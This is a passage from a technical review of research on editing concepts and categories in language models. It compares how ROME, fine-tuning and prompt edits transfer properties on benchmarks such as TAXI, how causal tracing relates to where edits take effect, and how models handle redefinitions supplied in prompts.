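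None of the three editing studies tests how editing a concept affects the narrower concepts below it, which is where level should matter most. If "person" took on the definition of "settlement", for example, a model would need to answer consistently whether military persons and jockeys are still persons. RelEdit's questions cover only the edited concept's superclass.

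## Whether properties follow a changed category

Much of what people believe about a thing comes from its category. Someone who has never seen a korat can infer that it has claws after hearing that it is a kind of cat. If a category edit changes more than a single sentence, it should also change inferences like this.

### Correcting a wrong answer

In an early test, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*) updated a model to accept a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and checked whether it also gave the right answer about a statement that follows, such as "a viper has a brain". The pairs came from LeapOfThought, a dataset in which each fact settles whether a linked claim is true or false. They kept 14,939 pairs and set aside 30% for testing.

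The researchers used RoBERTa-base (2019), a 125-million-parameter model that they had trained to label statements true or false. They updated only the facts it wrongly labelled false, about 6% of the test facts. Of the three methods they tested, one ran ordinary gradient descent on all the weights for 100 steps, and the other two used a second network to compute the change, as MEND does. All three corrected nearly every fact, and the model then gave the right answer for 72.5% to 75.5% of the linked claims. The differences between methods were within the margin of error.

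Before the updates, the model judged 58.3% of these claims correctly, compared with 85.6% for facts that it had labelled correctly from the start. The best update closed roughly three-fifths of that gap, which is much better than most weight edits do on the instance questions for definition edits. But this task was easier because vipers really are vertebrates, so whatever else the model had learned about them already supported the new answer.

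The effect also weakened with repeated updates. After ten in a row, accuracy on the linked claims was 61% for gradient descent and about 50% for the trained networks. Half the claims in the dataset are true, so guessing would score 50%.

Even without an update, the model connected categories and properties only loosely. If it labeled "a viper has a brain" false, it should also have labeled "a viper is a vertebrate" false, but it made inferences of this kind in only 16.5% of cases. Hase and colleagues note that it was biased toward answering "true". They also list some odd statements in the data, including "A sunlight is a good health". They give "a viper is venomous" as an example of a statement that should stay the same after an update, but LeapOfThought has no such statements, so it can't show whether updating one fact about vipers changes unrelated ones.

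### How TAXI tests a category edit

Testing what follows from an edit usually means writing out logical rules, which *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes as laborious and hard to scale. *TAXI*, which Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen wrote by hand, needs only the rule that a thing has the properties of its category. It also assigns subjects to false categories, so a model can't answer correctly from what it learned about the subject before the edit.

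The dataset has 41 categories in six groups, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Each category has two typical and two rare subjects, for 164 subjects in total. For dogs, the Labrador and the Chihuahua are typical, and the Pekingese and the Bichon Frise are rare. Moving every subject into every other category in its group gives 976 edits. The dataset also has 183 properties and 11,120 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,952 are about the new category and 9,168 are about properties.

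Suppose an edit changes a cobra's category from snake to dog. The editing method is given only the statement that a cobra is a kind of dog, not the properties. The published list for snakes includes hatching from an egg, scales, hissing, slithering and having no legs. The list for dogs has fur, four legs, barking, fetching, being born in a litter and five others. A typical question would begin "A sound a cobra makes is", with "bark" as the correct answer after the edit, "hiss" as the answer before it, and two to four random alternatives.

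Let $p(c)$ be the list for the old category $c$ and $p(c^*)$ the list for the new one. The model gets a question right if the correct option has the highest probability. *TAXI* reports three main scores:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model picks the new category.
- Consistency is the share of correct answers about properties in $p(c^*) \setminus p(c)$, which only the new category has. These should change.
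- Invariance is the share of correct answers about properties in $p(c^*) \cap p(c)$, which both categories have. These should stay the same.

The snake and dog lists share no properties, so when a cobra is reclassified as a dog, all ten dog properties count towards consistency and none towards invariance. The answer key even marks "four legs" as correct for the cobra. When a Labrador is reclassified as a cat, six properties are on both lists, including fur and being kept as a pet, while meowing and having kittens are new. "Has claws" also counts as new because only the cat list includes claws, although Labradors have them too. A model could therefore get a few consistency questions right without any edit.

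A model could score well on RelEdit's yes-or-no questions by answering "yes" to everything. The multiple-choice format prevents this because the model must pick one answer from options that include both the old property and the new one.

### Results on Llama 2

Powell and colleagues tested three ways of editing Llama 2 7B (2023). One of them, the prompt edit, put "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog", or an equivalent sentence, before each question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

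| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| – typical subjects | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| – rare subjects | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The unedited model scores 0.14 on consistency, below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing, because it has learned facts about the subjects. When asked what sound a cobra makes, it tends to choose "hiss", which is wrong under the changed category. A model that always gave the real-world answer would score close to zero. The right baseline for an edit that does nothing is therefore 0.14.

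Powell and colleagues correctly describe fine-tuning as no better than chance, but its score of 0.23 was still nine points above the unedited model's 0.14. Damage to the model could in principle produce such a gain, since random guessing would score 0.25. However, to reach 0.23 this way, the model would have to guess on about four-fifths of the questions, which would lower invariance to about 0.35, and invariance fell only to 0.73. Fine-tuning therefore probably transferred some properties, though very few for a method that changed the stated category 98% of the time.

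ROME transferred many more properties, even though over a fifth of its edits failed to make the new category the model's first choice. If consistency stayed at 0.14 after those failed edits, it must have averaged about 0.51 after the successful ones, slightly above the prompt edit. This estimate is rough because a failed edit might still have changed some properties. But it suggests that part of ROME's shortfall came from failed edits, which better settings might fix. The larger part came from edits that changed the category but left about half of the properties unchanged.

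The invariance scores are much higher, and Powell and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the methods preserve old properties more easily than they add new ones. But a shared property has the same right answer before and after the edit, so a model scores 0.78 even if the edit has no effect. Fine-tuning and ROME both score slightly lower than that. Only the prompt edit scores higher, perhaps because mentioning a cat, which also has fur, before a question about a Labrador makes the model more likely to choose "fur". Invariance also doesn't test properties particular to the subject, such as a Labrador's size. A Labrador that becomes a cat should presumably keep its size, or at least there is no obvious reason for it to take on a cat's.

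### Typical and rare subjects

Powell and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that rare subjects are easier to edit than typical ones. A plausible explanation would be that a model has seen less text about a Pekingese than about a Labrador, so it has weaker old associations to overcome. ROME's consistency is five points higher for rare subjects, but the unedited model's was already two points higher. The remaining three points are about as large as the expected sampling error, and the questions about any one subject are not independent. After subtracting the same two points, the difference is one point for fine-tuning and one point in the opposite direction for the prompt edit.

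The effect is small even though the typical names appear about ten times as often as the rare ones in Dolma, a text corpus of three trillion tokens. If frequency strongly protected a subject's old properties, the gap should have been larger.

### What people did when told to imagine

The 19 people in the human study each answered 100 questions sampled from *TAXI*. In one question, they had to imagine that a Martin D-28, which is a guitar, was a kind of trumpet, and then say whether it had three valves, 17 pads, six strings or 88 keys. The best participant chose the expected answer 95 times out of 100.

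The paper calls the human and model tasks identical, but the people received more help. Their instructions told them to imagine that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, and gave a worked example in which a parrot that is a kind of fish has scales and swims in the water. The prompt edit gave Llama 2 only the sentence beginning "Imagine that". The human score therefore shows that people know what trumpets are like and can apply a rule they have just been told, but not how often they would apply it unprompted. Adding the same instructions to the model's prompt would make the comparison fairer, and nobody seems to have tried it.

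Imagining something also differs from believing it. A participant who imagines that a guitar is a trumpet can ignore the strings, because the result doesn't have to fit with anything else. Someone who changed their mind about a real category would be more selective. People who learn that whales are mammals infer that whales breathe air and produce milk, but they don't infer that whales have legs, and they still believe that whales live in the sea. They keep what they have good evidence for and revise what they had assumed from the old category. A model that revised its beliefs this selectively would lose points on *TAXI*'s questions.

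The human score is therefore a better target for a prompt edit than for a weight edit, because a prompt edit involves the same kind of pretence. Still, people agreed with the answer key often enough that badly chosen questions can't be the main reason for ROME's score of 0.43.

### When the edited name is missing

In all the table's questions, the edited name appears near the beginning and the question is about the thing it names. This probably makes them easier than questions about instances of a redefined concept. To infer that a Labrador now meows, a model needs to connect "Labrador" with "cat", and it already connects cats with meowing. To infer that Victoria University Press is no longer a publisher, it has to recall the new definition of "publisher", recall what the press is, and determine that the two don't match. The question contains the word "publisher" but is about the press, which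 the edit never mentioned.

A closer equivalent would be to say that Rex is a Labrador and ask what sound Rex makes, or to describe a Labrador without naming it. *TAXI* does include a reversed form of each question, such as "One type of cow is a", where the edited name appears only among the answers. On these questions, edit success was 0.05 for fine-tuning and 0.10 for ROME. Powell and colleagues expected these low scores, because the models predict text from left to right, and an edit tied to a name has no effect until the name appears. The prompt edit scored 1.00, but they suspect that the model was simply repeating a name it had just read.

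Replacing the name with a picture has a similar effect. In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited facts in LLaVA-1.5 (2023), a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. For example, an edit might make William Gibson the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*. ROME scored 97.8% when the question named the subject, but 30.6% when it showed a picture instead, such as the book's cover. Fine-tuning scored 99.3% with pictures, but it often gave the edited answer for other subjects too, so its score is weak evidence that the model recognized the pictured subject.

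A high consistency score could also come from word association. If an edit makes "cat" more active whenever "Labrador" appears, the model will favor "meow" even if it has inferred nothing from the category. Invented properties would help separate association from inference. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses properties such as "is daxable" to study inheritance in unedited models, and suggests extending the work to edited ones. One could teach a model that cats are daxable, edit it to classify Labradors as cats, and then test whether it treats Labradors as daxable.

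### Categories in images

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of *TAXI* with newer models or editing methods. The nearest recent experiments use vision-language models, which take images and text together. Most of these experiments change what the model calls the thing in a picture.

Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, corrected such names in two sizes of Qwen3-VL and in Gemma 3 12B. In one example, the model has to learn the name of a nadaswaram, a wind instrument, from a photograph. They avoided false names because if an edit relabels a nadaswaram as an oboe, it is unclear what the model should call a real oboe.

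Most methods got the edited name right more than 90% of the time. The researchers then showed the same photograph and asked for a fact, such as the region where people commonly play the instrument at weddings. Scores ranged from 8% to 28%, depending on the model and method. In a sample of about 1,300 answers to these questions, editing corrected 98 wrong answers, made 75 correct ones wrong, and left the rest unchanged.

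The low scores are partly due to facts the models never learned. Before any edit, the three models could answer only 32% to 43% of the factual questions even when the text named the concept, and the edited concepts were ones that the model had failed to recognize. A better measure would count only facts the model can already give when it reads the concept's name. Nikandrou and colleagues also suggest that the name may become available too late in the network, after the layers that recall facts. But fine-tuning the part before all those layers, which connects the image encoder to the language model, gave scores only two to five points higher than fine-tuning the last layer did.

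Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, found a clearer split between names and facts. They edited individuals instead of categories, for example by making a model that recognized Joe Biden in a photograph call him Donald Trump. After MEND edits to LLaVA-1.5, the model gave the new name 99% of the time. But when asked for facts about the person in the picture, such as which university they had attended, it gave the old person's details 92% of the time, as often as before the edit. The edits also affected questions asked without a picture. When asked for Biden's full name, for example, the edited model would answer "Donald Trump". Such mistakes occurred in 97% of cases, compared with 26% before editing. The model seems to have learned that one name stands for the other, not that the picture shows someone else.

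A model that learns a new label for something can also infer the broader category it belongs to, but it doesn't always do so. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) trained only the connection between an image encoder and a small Qwen3 language model. They taught the combined model to recognize narrow categories such as "koala" without showing it any image labelled "animal". It could still identify new pictures of koalas as animals at a rate above chance, so it must have used what the language model had learned from text.

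They then trained the model on false labels. When they labeled pictures of hummus "cardinal" and pictures of bandages "parrot", the model did no better than chance at saying that these pictures showed birds. It succeeded when they shuffled labels within a category, so that eagles were labeled "cardinal" and pheasants "parrot". They conclude that the pictures in a category have to look alike for the superclass to carry over. But this success can't show that the model would follow a label against the evidence of the picture, because "bird" is correct for both the picture and its false label. The model didn't follow the label in the hummus example, where the two conflict.

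Changing a model's internal activity while it processes an image produces a similar conflict. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction for "tractor" from Qwen3-VL-8B's representation of an image and added the one for "revolver". The model then described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, with wheels, a licence plate and a driver. The forum post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* reports a smaller experiment on LLaVA-1.5, in which swapping two concepts made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat, though it still mentioned the spots.

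By *TAXI*'s standard, the revolver with wheels is a failed edit because the new category should have replaced the tractor's properties. But the researchers had not changed the other features of the image, and the wheels were still visible. A person who had to accept that the object was a revolver would probably describe it similarly.

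## Why edits to a definition stay local

A model can state a new definition of "publisher" and still classify most publishers as it did before. One possible explanation is that the edit changes only what the model retrieves when it reads the word "publisher". Another is that the model uses different parts of its network to state definitions and to classify instances. A third is that it stores facts about a publisher such as Victoria University Press with that publisher's name, so it can answer questions about the press without using the definition of "publisher". More than one of these explanations could be true, and different editing methods may fail for different reasons.

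### Three questions about a publisher

Suppose ROME has given "publisher" the definition "very tall building" by making one matrix return a new value for the name's key. The update formula also determines what happens to every other key $k$ that reaches the matrix:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $\alpha(k)$ sets how much of the change each token receives. It is 1 for the key of "publisher" and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it.

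In the prompt "The definition of publisher is", $\alpha$ is about 1 at the last token of "publisher", so the matrix returns the new value. Attention in later layers carries that value to "is", where the model predicts the next word. The answer changes because ROME set the value to make the model predict "very tall building" here.

The model reads the question "Does Victoria University Press belong to category publisher?" from left to right, so it processes the press's name before "publisher". At the name, $\alpha$ is near 0, and the model retrieves the same information about the press as before the edit. At "publisher", it retrieves the new value. If that value carries usable information about tall buildings, the model could work out that the press isn't one. But ROME only searched for a value that would make the model produce certain words after a certain prompt. The model might answer "no"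 only because "publisher" no longer matches what it associates with the press.

The answer to "Does Victoria University Press print books?" stays "yes" because no token in the question has a key much like that of "publisher". If the edit changed only the meaning of a word, "yes" is also correct, because the press still prints books. Such an edit should affect only sentences that contain the word, so it isn't a fault in itself that ROME's change is tied to the name. A changed answer to the membership question is harder to interpret, because it could come from a disturbed representation of the word rather than from reasoning with the new definition.

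### Evidence for a disturbed word

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found that naming the subject of an edit was often enough to bring up the edited answer, even when the question asked for something else. For example, after an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they asked when Microsoft was founded. In GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer on such questions from 0.6% to 54.2%, while the probability of the correct answer fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. When the question kept the relation but changed the subject, as in "Who is the founder of Amazon?", the edited answer had a probability of only 2.5%.

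Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, seems to link the new answer to the form of the question at least as much as to the subject's name. In the fine-tuned GPT-J, the edited answer had a probability of 37.5% for other questions about the same subject and 56.5% for the same question about other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.8% and 12.0%.

This difference may explain the odd results for Llama 2, where fine-tuning produced the best definitions and almost no Instance Change, while ROME did the reverse. The paraphrases in ConceptEdit are all requests for a definition. If fine-tuning teaches the model a response to such requests, it will do well on them without changing the model's answers about membership. ROME's change is tied to the concept's name, which appears in both kinds of question. The locality scores for Llama 2 fit this account, since fine-tuning altered about 15% of the tokens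 in other concepts' definitions and ROME about 7%. On Mistral, however, ROME altered slightly more than fine-tuning did. Zhang and colleagues studied facts with short answers, so extending their findings to definitions is a guess.

ROME's penalty on changes to what follows "publisher is a" may also help keep edits local, but it can't be the main reason, because fine-tuning has no such penalty and changed far fewer answers about instances than ROME did.

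Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, conclude more broadly that ROME alters associations between tokens, not knowledge. They argue that an edit should work in reverse, so a model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. An edit should also carry over to synonyms, such as from "toothache" to "tooth pain". ROME fails both tests. When they used it on grammatical agreement instead of facts, its effect again did not extend beyond the altered word. The synonym test is fair for facts but needs care with definitions, because someone who stipulates a new meaning for "publisher" has not redefined "publishing house", which should keep the old meaning.

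To separate a disturbed word from reasoning, an experimenter could give one name two definitions that share nearly all their words but classify the old instances differently. In one copy of the model, "publisher" would mean "organization that makes cars", and in another, "organization that does not make cars". Victoria University Press fits only the definition with "not". The measure would be

$$\Delta = p_{\text{fit}} - p_{\text{misfit}},$$

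where $p_{\text{fit}}$ is the share of old instances that the model accepts when they fit the new definition, and $p_{\text{misfit}}$ is the share it accepts when they don't. A model that applied the definitions would have a $\Delta$ near 1. If the edits only disturbed the word, they should disturb it about equally, which would leave $\Delta$ near 0.

The shared wording also controls for association. After an ordinary edit, a model might accept the Empire State Building as a publisher only because the edit linked the word "publisher" to "building". The experimenter would first have to check that the unedited model can apply both definitions when they are in its prompt, since small models often mishandle "not". ConceptEdit gives each name two new definitions, but most old instances fit neither, so its data can't be used for this test.

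### Tracing definitions and instances in Llama 2

Wang and colleagues looked inside Llama 2 7B Chat for signs that it handles definitions and instances differently. They used causal tracing, the method of adding noise and restoring hidden states that Meng and colleagues had developed for facts, with noise three times as large as the usual spread of the word vectors. The indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ is the amount of the answer's probability that comes back when $h$ alone returns to its normal value:

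$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

Their main example was "publisher", with results averaged over its instances where the prompt names one.

| Prompt | Words with noise | Where restoring helped most |
|---|---|---|
| "[instance] is a type of" | Instance | MLPs at the name, attention near the end of the prompt |
| "The definition of [concept] is" | Concept | Both MLPs and attention at the name; near the end, attention in the middle layers and MLPs in the last few |
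| "Whether [instance] is a type of [concept]" | Both | The last token, with attention important in ten layers that the paper treats as early ones |

Wang and colleagues suggest that these differences could explain why methods such as ROME change a definition more readily than answers about instances. ROME rewrites an MLP, while the link between an instance and its concept seems to depend more on attention. But attention in later layers works on hidden states that the edited MLP has already changed, so an edit can affect what attention passes on without changing the weights of the attention layers. The division between MLPs and attention also can't explain why fine-tuning and ROME, which both change MLP weights, had very different effects on Llama 2's answers about instances.

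The evidence is also thin, because the paper shows traces for only two concepts, "publisher" and "school", whereas Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 facts. The definition prompt doesn't mention an instance, so each concept's definition trace comes from one sentence. The three prompts differ in wording, in which words receive noise and in what counts as the answer, and any of these differences could change the result.

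Wording alone can change which layer matters most when a model recalls a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for this kind of analysis, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different sentences and found that the most important layer was 16 for one, 12 for another and 20 for the last. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to the general explanation for why edits stay local, since it found that recall of single facts was concentrated in the network while reasoning across several facts was spread out. But it is a proof of concept and did not study redefined concepts.

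### Whether a location shows where to edit

Even a reliable trace might not help an editor. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to overwrite each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised the figure to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

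They attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that a strong change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They tried to restore the connection with four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most in the variant that copied the noise from causal tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

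In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing shows where a model carries information in normal use, but an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. If so, Wang and colleagues' traces, which cover only two concepts, still describe the unedited model but don't explain why the edits failed.

Hase and colleagues also measured whether edits changed the target fact and its paraphrases while sparing similar subjects. They did not measure further consequences, for which location could still matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing tends to pick out the components that extract a fact for the output, and that edits are more robust when they target the components that look it up. The usefulness of tracing may also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from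 left to right. Tracing results correlated with editing success across layers at 0.98 in LLaDA, but the relationship did not carry over to Dream. Wang and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so the obvious experiment for definition edits is to move the edit from layer to layer and record the answers about instances.

### Stored or inferred properties

An edit to a concept can change a model's answers about an instance only if the model uses the concept to produce those answers, and it may not. A model trained on many sentences about robins flying can store "can fly" with "robin" and never use the fact that robins are birds. Editing "bird" would then leave its answers about robins unchanged.

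Invented words can be used to test for inference because a model has no stored facts about them. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) did this in *COMPS* with 22 models of up to 6 billion parameters. They first compared the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin". Over 49,280 such pairs, the models gave the higher probability after the right concept 68.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then introduced a new animal, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", and accuracy was 68.9%.

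That looks like inheritance, but the models did much worse when a second new animal appeared. If "A dax is a penguin" came before the sentence about the wug, accuracy in choosing the right animal fell to 59.2%. If it came between that sentence and the conclusion, accuracy was 47.2%. GPT-J, which ConceptEdit later edited, scored about 24% in this condition, even though the test counted only properties that it had assigned correctly to the familiar animals. It mostly gave the property to whichever new animal it had read about last. So at least one of the edited models was bad at applying a category even when the prompt stated it, and no editing method could be expected to supply that ability.

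Later models did better. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra tested four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked questions such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The other half did not, though some of those pairs were very similar. For example, by a measure based on human judgements, a bee resembles the category "bird" more than a penguin does. The models answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs, so they did use category membership. But they also tended more towards "yes" when the two things were similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the human-judgement measure.

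Some of that correlation could arise because members of a category tend to resemble it, but a further experiment makes this less likely to explain all of it. Rodriguez and colleagues searched for a set of directions in the hidden state that represents "B is a kind of A". They copied the values along these directions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. This worked in 80% to 85% of ordinary cases, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where membership and similarity conflicted. The models appear to represent membership and similarity together.

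Rodriguez and colleagues therefore question an assumption they find in both *TAXI* and ConceptEdit, that a new category should bring its consequences regardless of similarity. After a definition edit, Victoria University Press still resembles other publishers in every respect the model has learned, and a Labrador still resembles other dogs.

### How categories form during training

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) traces where this structure comes from. The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. Each entity shared six properties with its nearest neighbour, four with each of the next two and two with each of the other four. They described these properties in sentences of made-up words, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never named the categories. They then resumed training partly trained Pythia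 and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 steps on the models' usual text mixed with the invented facts, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

One entity also received a probe property $P$ that its nearest neighbour $E$ did not. Six more distant entities each received a property $C_i$ of their own. The question was whether the model would extend $P$ to $E$ more readily than it extended the others. Averaged over a set $F$ of 12 sentence templates, the advantage is

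$$A = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\Big(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(C_i \mid f(E))\Big)$$

The advantage was positive but disappeared when the training text left out the shared properties. The models had therefore learned something about $E$ that no sentence stated. In OLMo 2 1B, the researchers could reconstruct the entire tree from the similarities between hidden states.

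Two of the results bear directly on editing. First, with the same amount of invented text, larger models learned individual facts faster but generalized less. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, generalized better than the larger ones, and OLMo 2 1B did better than the 7-billion-parameter version. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a model with room to store each fact separately relies less on categories. Second, when they regrouped the same entities under a new category tree, models that had already learned the old tree learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old tree.

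The experiment used a small, tidy tree and repeated its facts far more often than rare facts appear in real text, and the researchers expect that larger models might generalize with more exposure. Still, it suggests why editing one sentence has so little effect. In these models, a category consists of many overlapping facts about its members. Sobotka and colleagues point out that a label such as "is an animal" would count as one more shared property. An edit that calls a Labrador a cat changes the label but leaves barking, fetching and its other dog properties in place, and these still support the old grouping.

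### Which failures each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The edit disturbs the name | The model drops old instances without gaining new ones | ROME on Llama 2 comes close |
| The edit teaches a response to requests for a definition | Good definitions, unchanged answers about instances | Fine-tuning on Llama 2 fits well |
| Other components handle membership | Answers about instances depend on which layer or module the edit changes | Untested for definition edits |
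| The model stores properties with each instance | Familiar things resist a new category more than obscure ones | *TAXI* shows a gap of a few points at most |
| The model relies on similarity | Properties transfer better between similar categories, such as dog to cat, than between distant ones, such as snake to dog | *TAXI* has the data, but its published scores don't separate these cases |

Disturbance to the name can't explain all of ROME's effects. On Mistral, ROME apparently moved old and new instances in opposite directions, while a general disturbance should have moved both the same way. Some content of the new definition must have affected those answers, though perhaps only as an association between words.

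Storage alone doesn't fully explain the results either. If a model had stored every property of a Labrador with the name "Labrador", moving Labradors to a new category should have left *TAXI*'s consistency score unchanged, but ROME roughly tripled it. Most likely, a model infers some properties from the category and stores others with the thing itself. To find out which are which, one could extend the test with daxable cats by also teaching the model an invented property of Labradors. Labradors should keep this second property after an edit that makes them cats.

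## Giving the new definition in the prompt

When the line "Definition of publisher: very tall building" appears above a question about Victoria University Press, the model can use the whole definition as it works out the answer, instead of relying on one altered vector at the word "publisher", as it would after a weight edit. But a prompt edit leaves the old meaning in the model's weights, and this can conflict with the new definition. In *TAXI*, for example, a prompt edit transferred less than half of the new category's properties, hardly more than ROME did.

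### The Redefine task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners. One of them, Redefine, gives familiar symbols and words new meanings. In a typical item, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. Redefine has 1,244 items, and human checkers agreed with the answer key on every item in their sample.

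The trends were noisy, but in every series of models the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below it. These included the two largest models overall, Chinchilla and PaLM (both 2022). McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

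The small models may have succeeded only by copying, though. In the π item, the only number in the prompt starts with 4, so a model that repeated what it had just read would choose the right answer. If many items are like this, larger models stopped copying before they learned to follow the redefinition, and performance should eventually recover as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports such recoveries on six of the eleven prize tasks with PaLM 540B. Four tasks still got steadily worse with size, but one worked example in the prompt made their trends flat or U-shaped.

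Choosing a digit takes little reasoning. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test, in which the model must use a definition to work out who a pronoun refers to. It starts from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where the meaning of "feared" shows that "they" are the councilmen. It replaces the key word with an invented one, such as "plested", and supplies a definition. Another version uses an existing word with a new meaning instead.

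The table gives PaLM 540B's accuracy on sentences from two collections when the definition came first, as it does in a prompt edit. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Winograd (180 sentences) | WinoGrande (316 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Original word, no definition | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Invented word | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 66.1 | 60.8 |

PaLM scored six points lower with familiar words than with invented ones in one collection, and two points lower in the other. These gaps are small for tests of this size, but familiar words were also harder when the definition came after the sentence. Most of the loss came from PaLM's trouble using any written definition, rather than from a word's old meaning getting in the way.

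### What became of the 2023 finding

The best current models rarely fail on Redefine. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three recent models on all 1,244 items. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the redefinitions, Astra and Terra each gave the ordinary answer about 98% of the time, so they had not lost the old meanings.

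Three models from two companies are too few to show whether larger models still do worse, and other studies disagree. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave physical constants and units of measure new values and found that larger models did worse and were more confident when wrong. *Code over Words* (2026) reports that Llama 3 70B (2024) was worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at following counterintuitive rule changes written in plain language. When the researchers wrote the same kind of rule as code, by assigning values to variables, the larger model did much better. This suggests that it could reason with the new rule but that ordinary words triggered their usual associations.

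Giving a model more time to reason is another way to add computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the prize tasks. Results mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning, but the trends on Redefine and similar tasks varied.

Size appears to help in the most tightly controlled of these studies. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how strongly an old meaning competes with a new one even when the model gets the answer right. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and ask for a related word. The new answer $t$ is "forest", and the tempting old associate $d$ is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". The score for each prompt is

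$$S = \log P(t) - \log P(d),$$

and the interference is $S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$.

In Gemma 2 2B Instruct (2024), $S$ averaged 16.64 for the controls and was 8.03 for "doctor". The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so it was following the definition. But the old association had cut that ratio by a factor of more than 5,000. Average interference was positive in all 11 open models tested, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters, and typically cut the ratio by a factor of 4 to 15. Interference was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It was larger for words with stronger old associations, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite.

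The 2023 trend has not held generally, though the conflict behind it is still measurable in small open models. Redefine may now be too easy to reveal that conflict in the best models.

### Supplied meanings in translation

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (November 2026), Wu, Court and Elsner tested whether models use a new meaning while doing another task. They gave 150 Mandarin nouns new English meanings, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing those nouns. The models were GPT-5.5 and eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

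When the new meaning came from a different category, the models adopted it in 75% of translations. The rate was 86% for sentences that suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness, and 64% for those that suited the old one. When both meanings came from the same category and fitted the sentence equally well, the rate was 80%, so the models were not adopting the new meaning just to make sense of an odd sentence. In each of the four open model families, the larger model adopted the new meaning more often than the smaller one.

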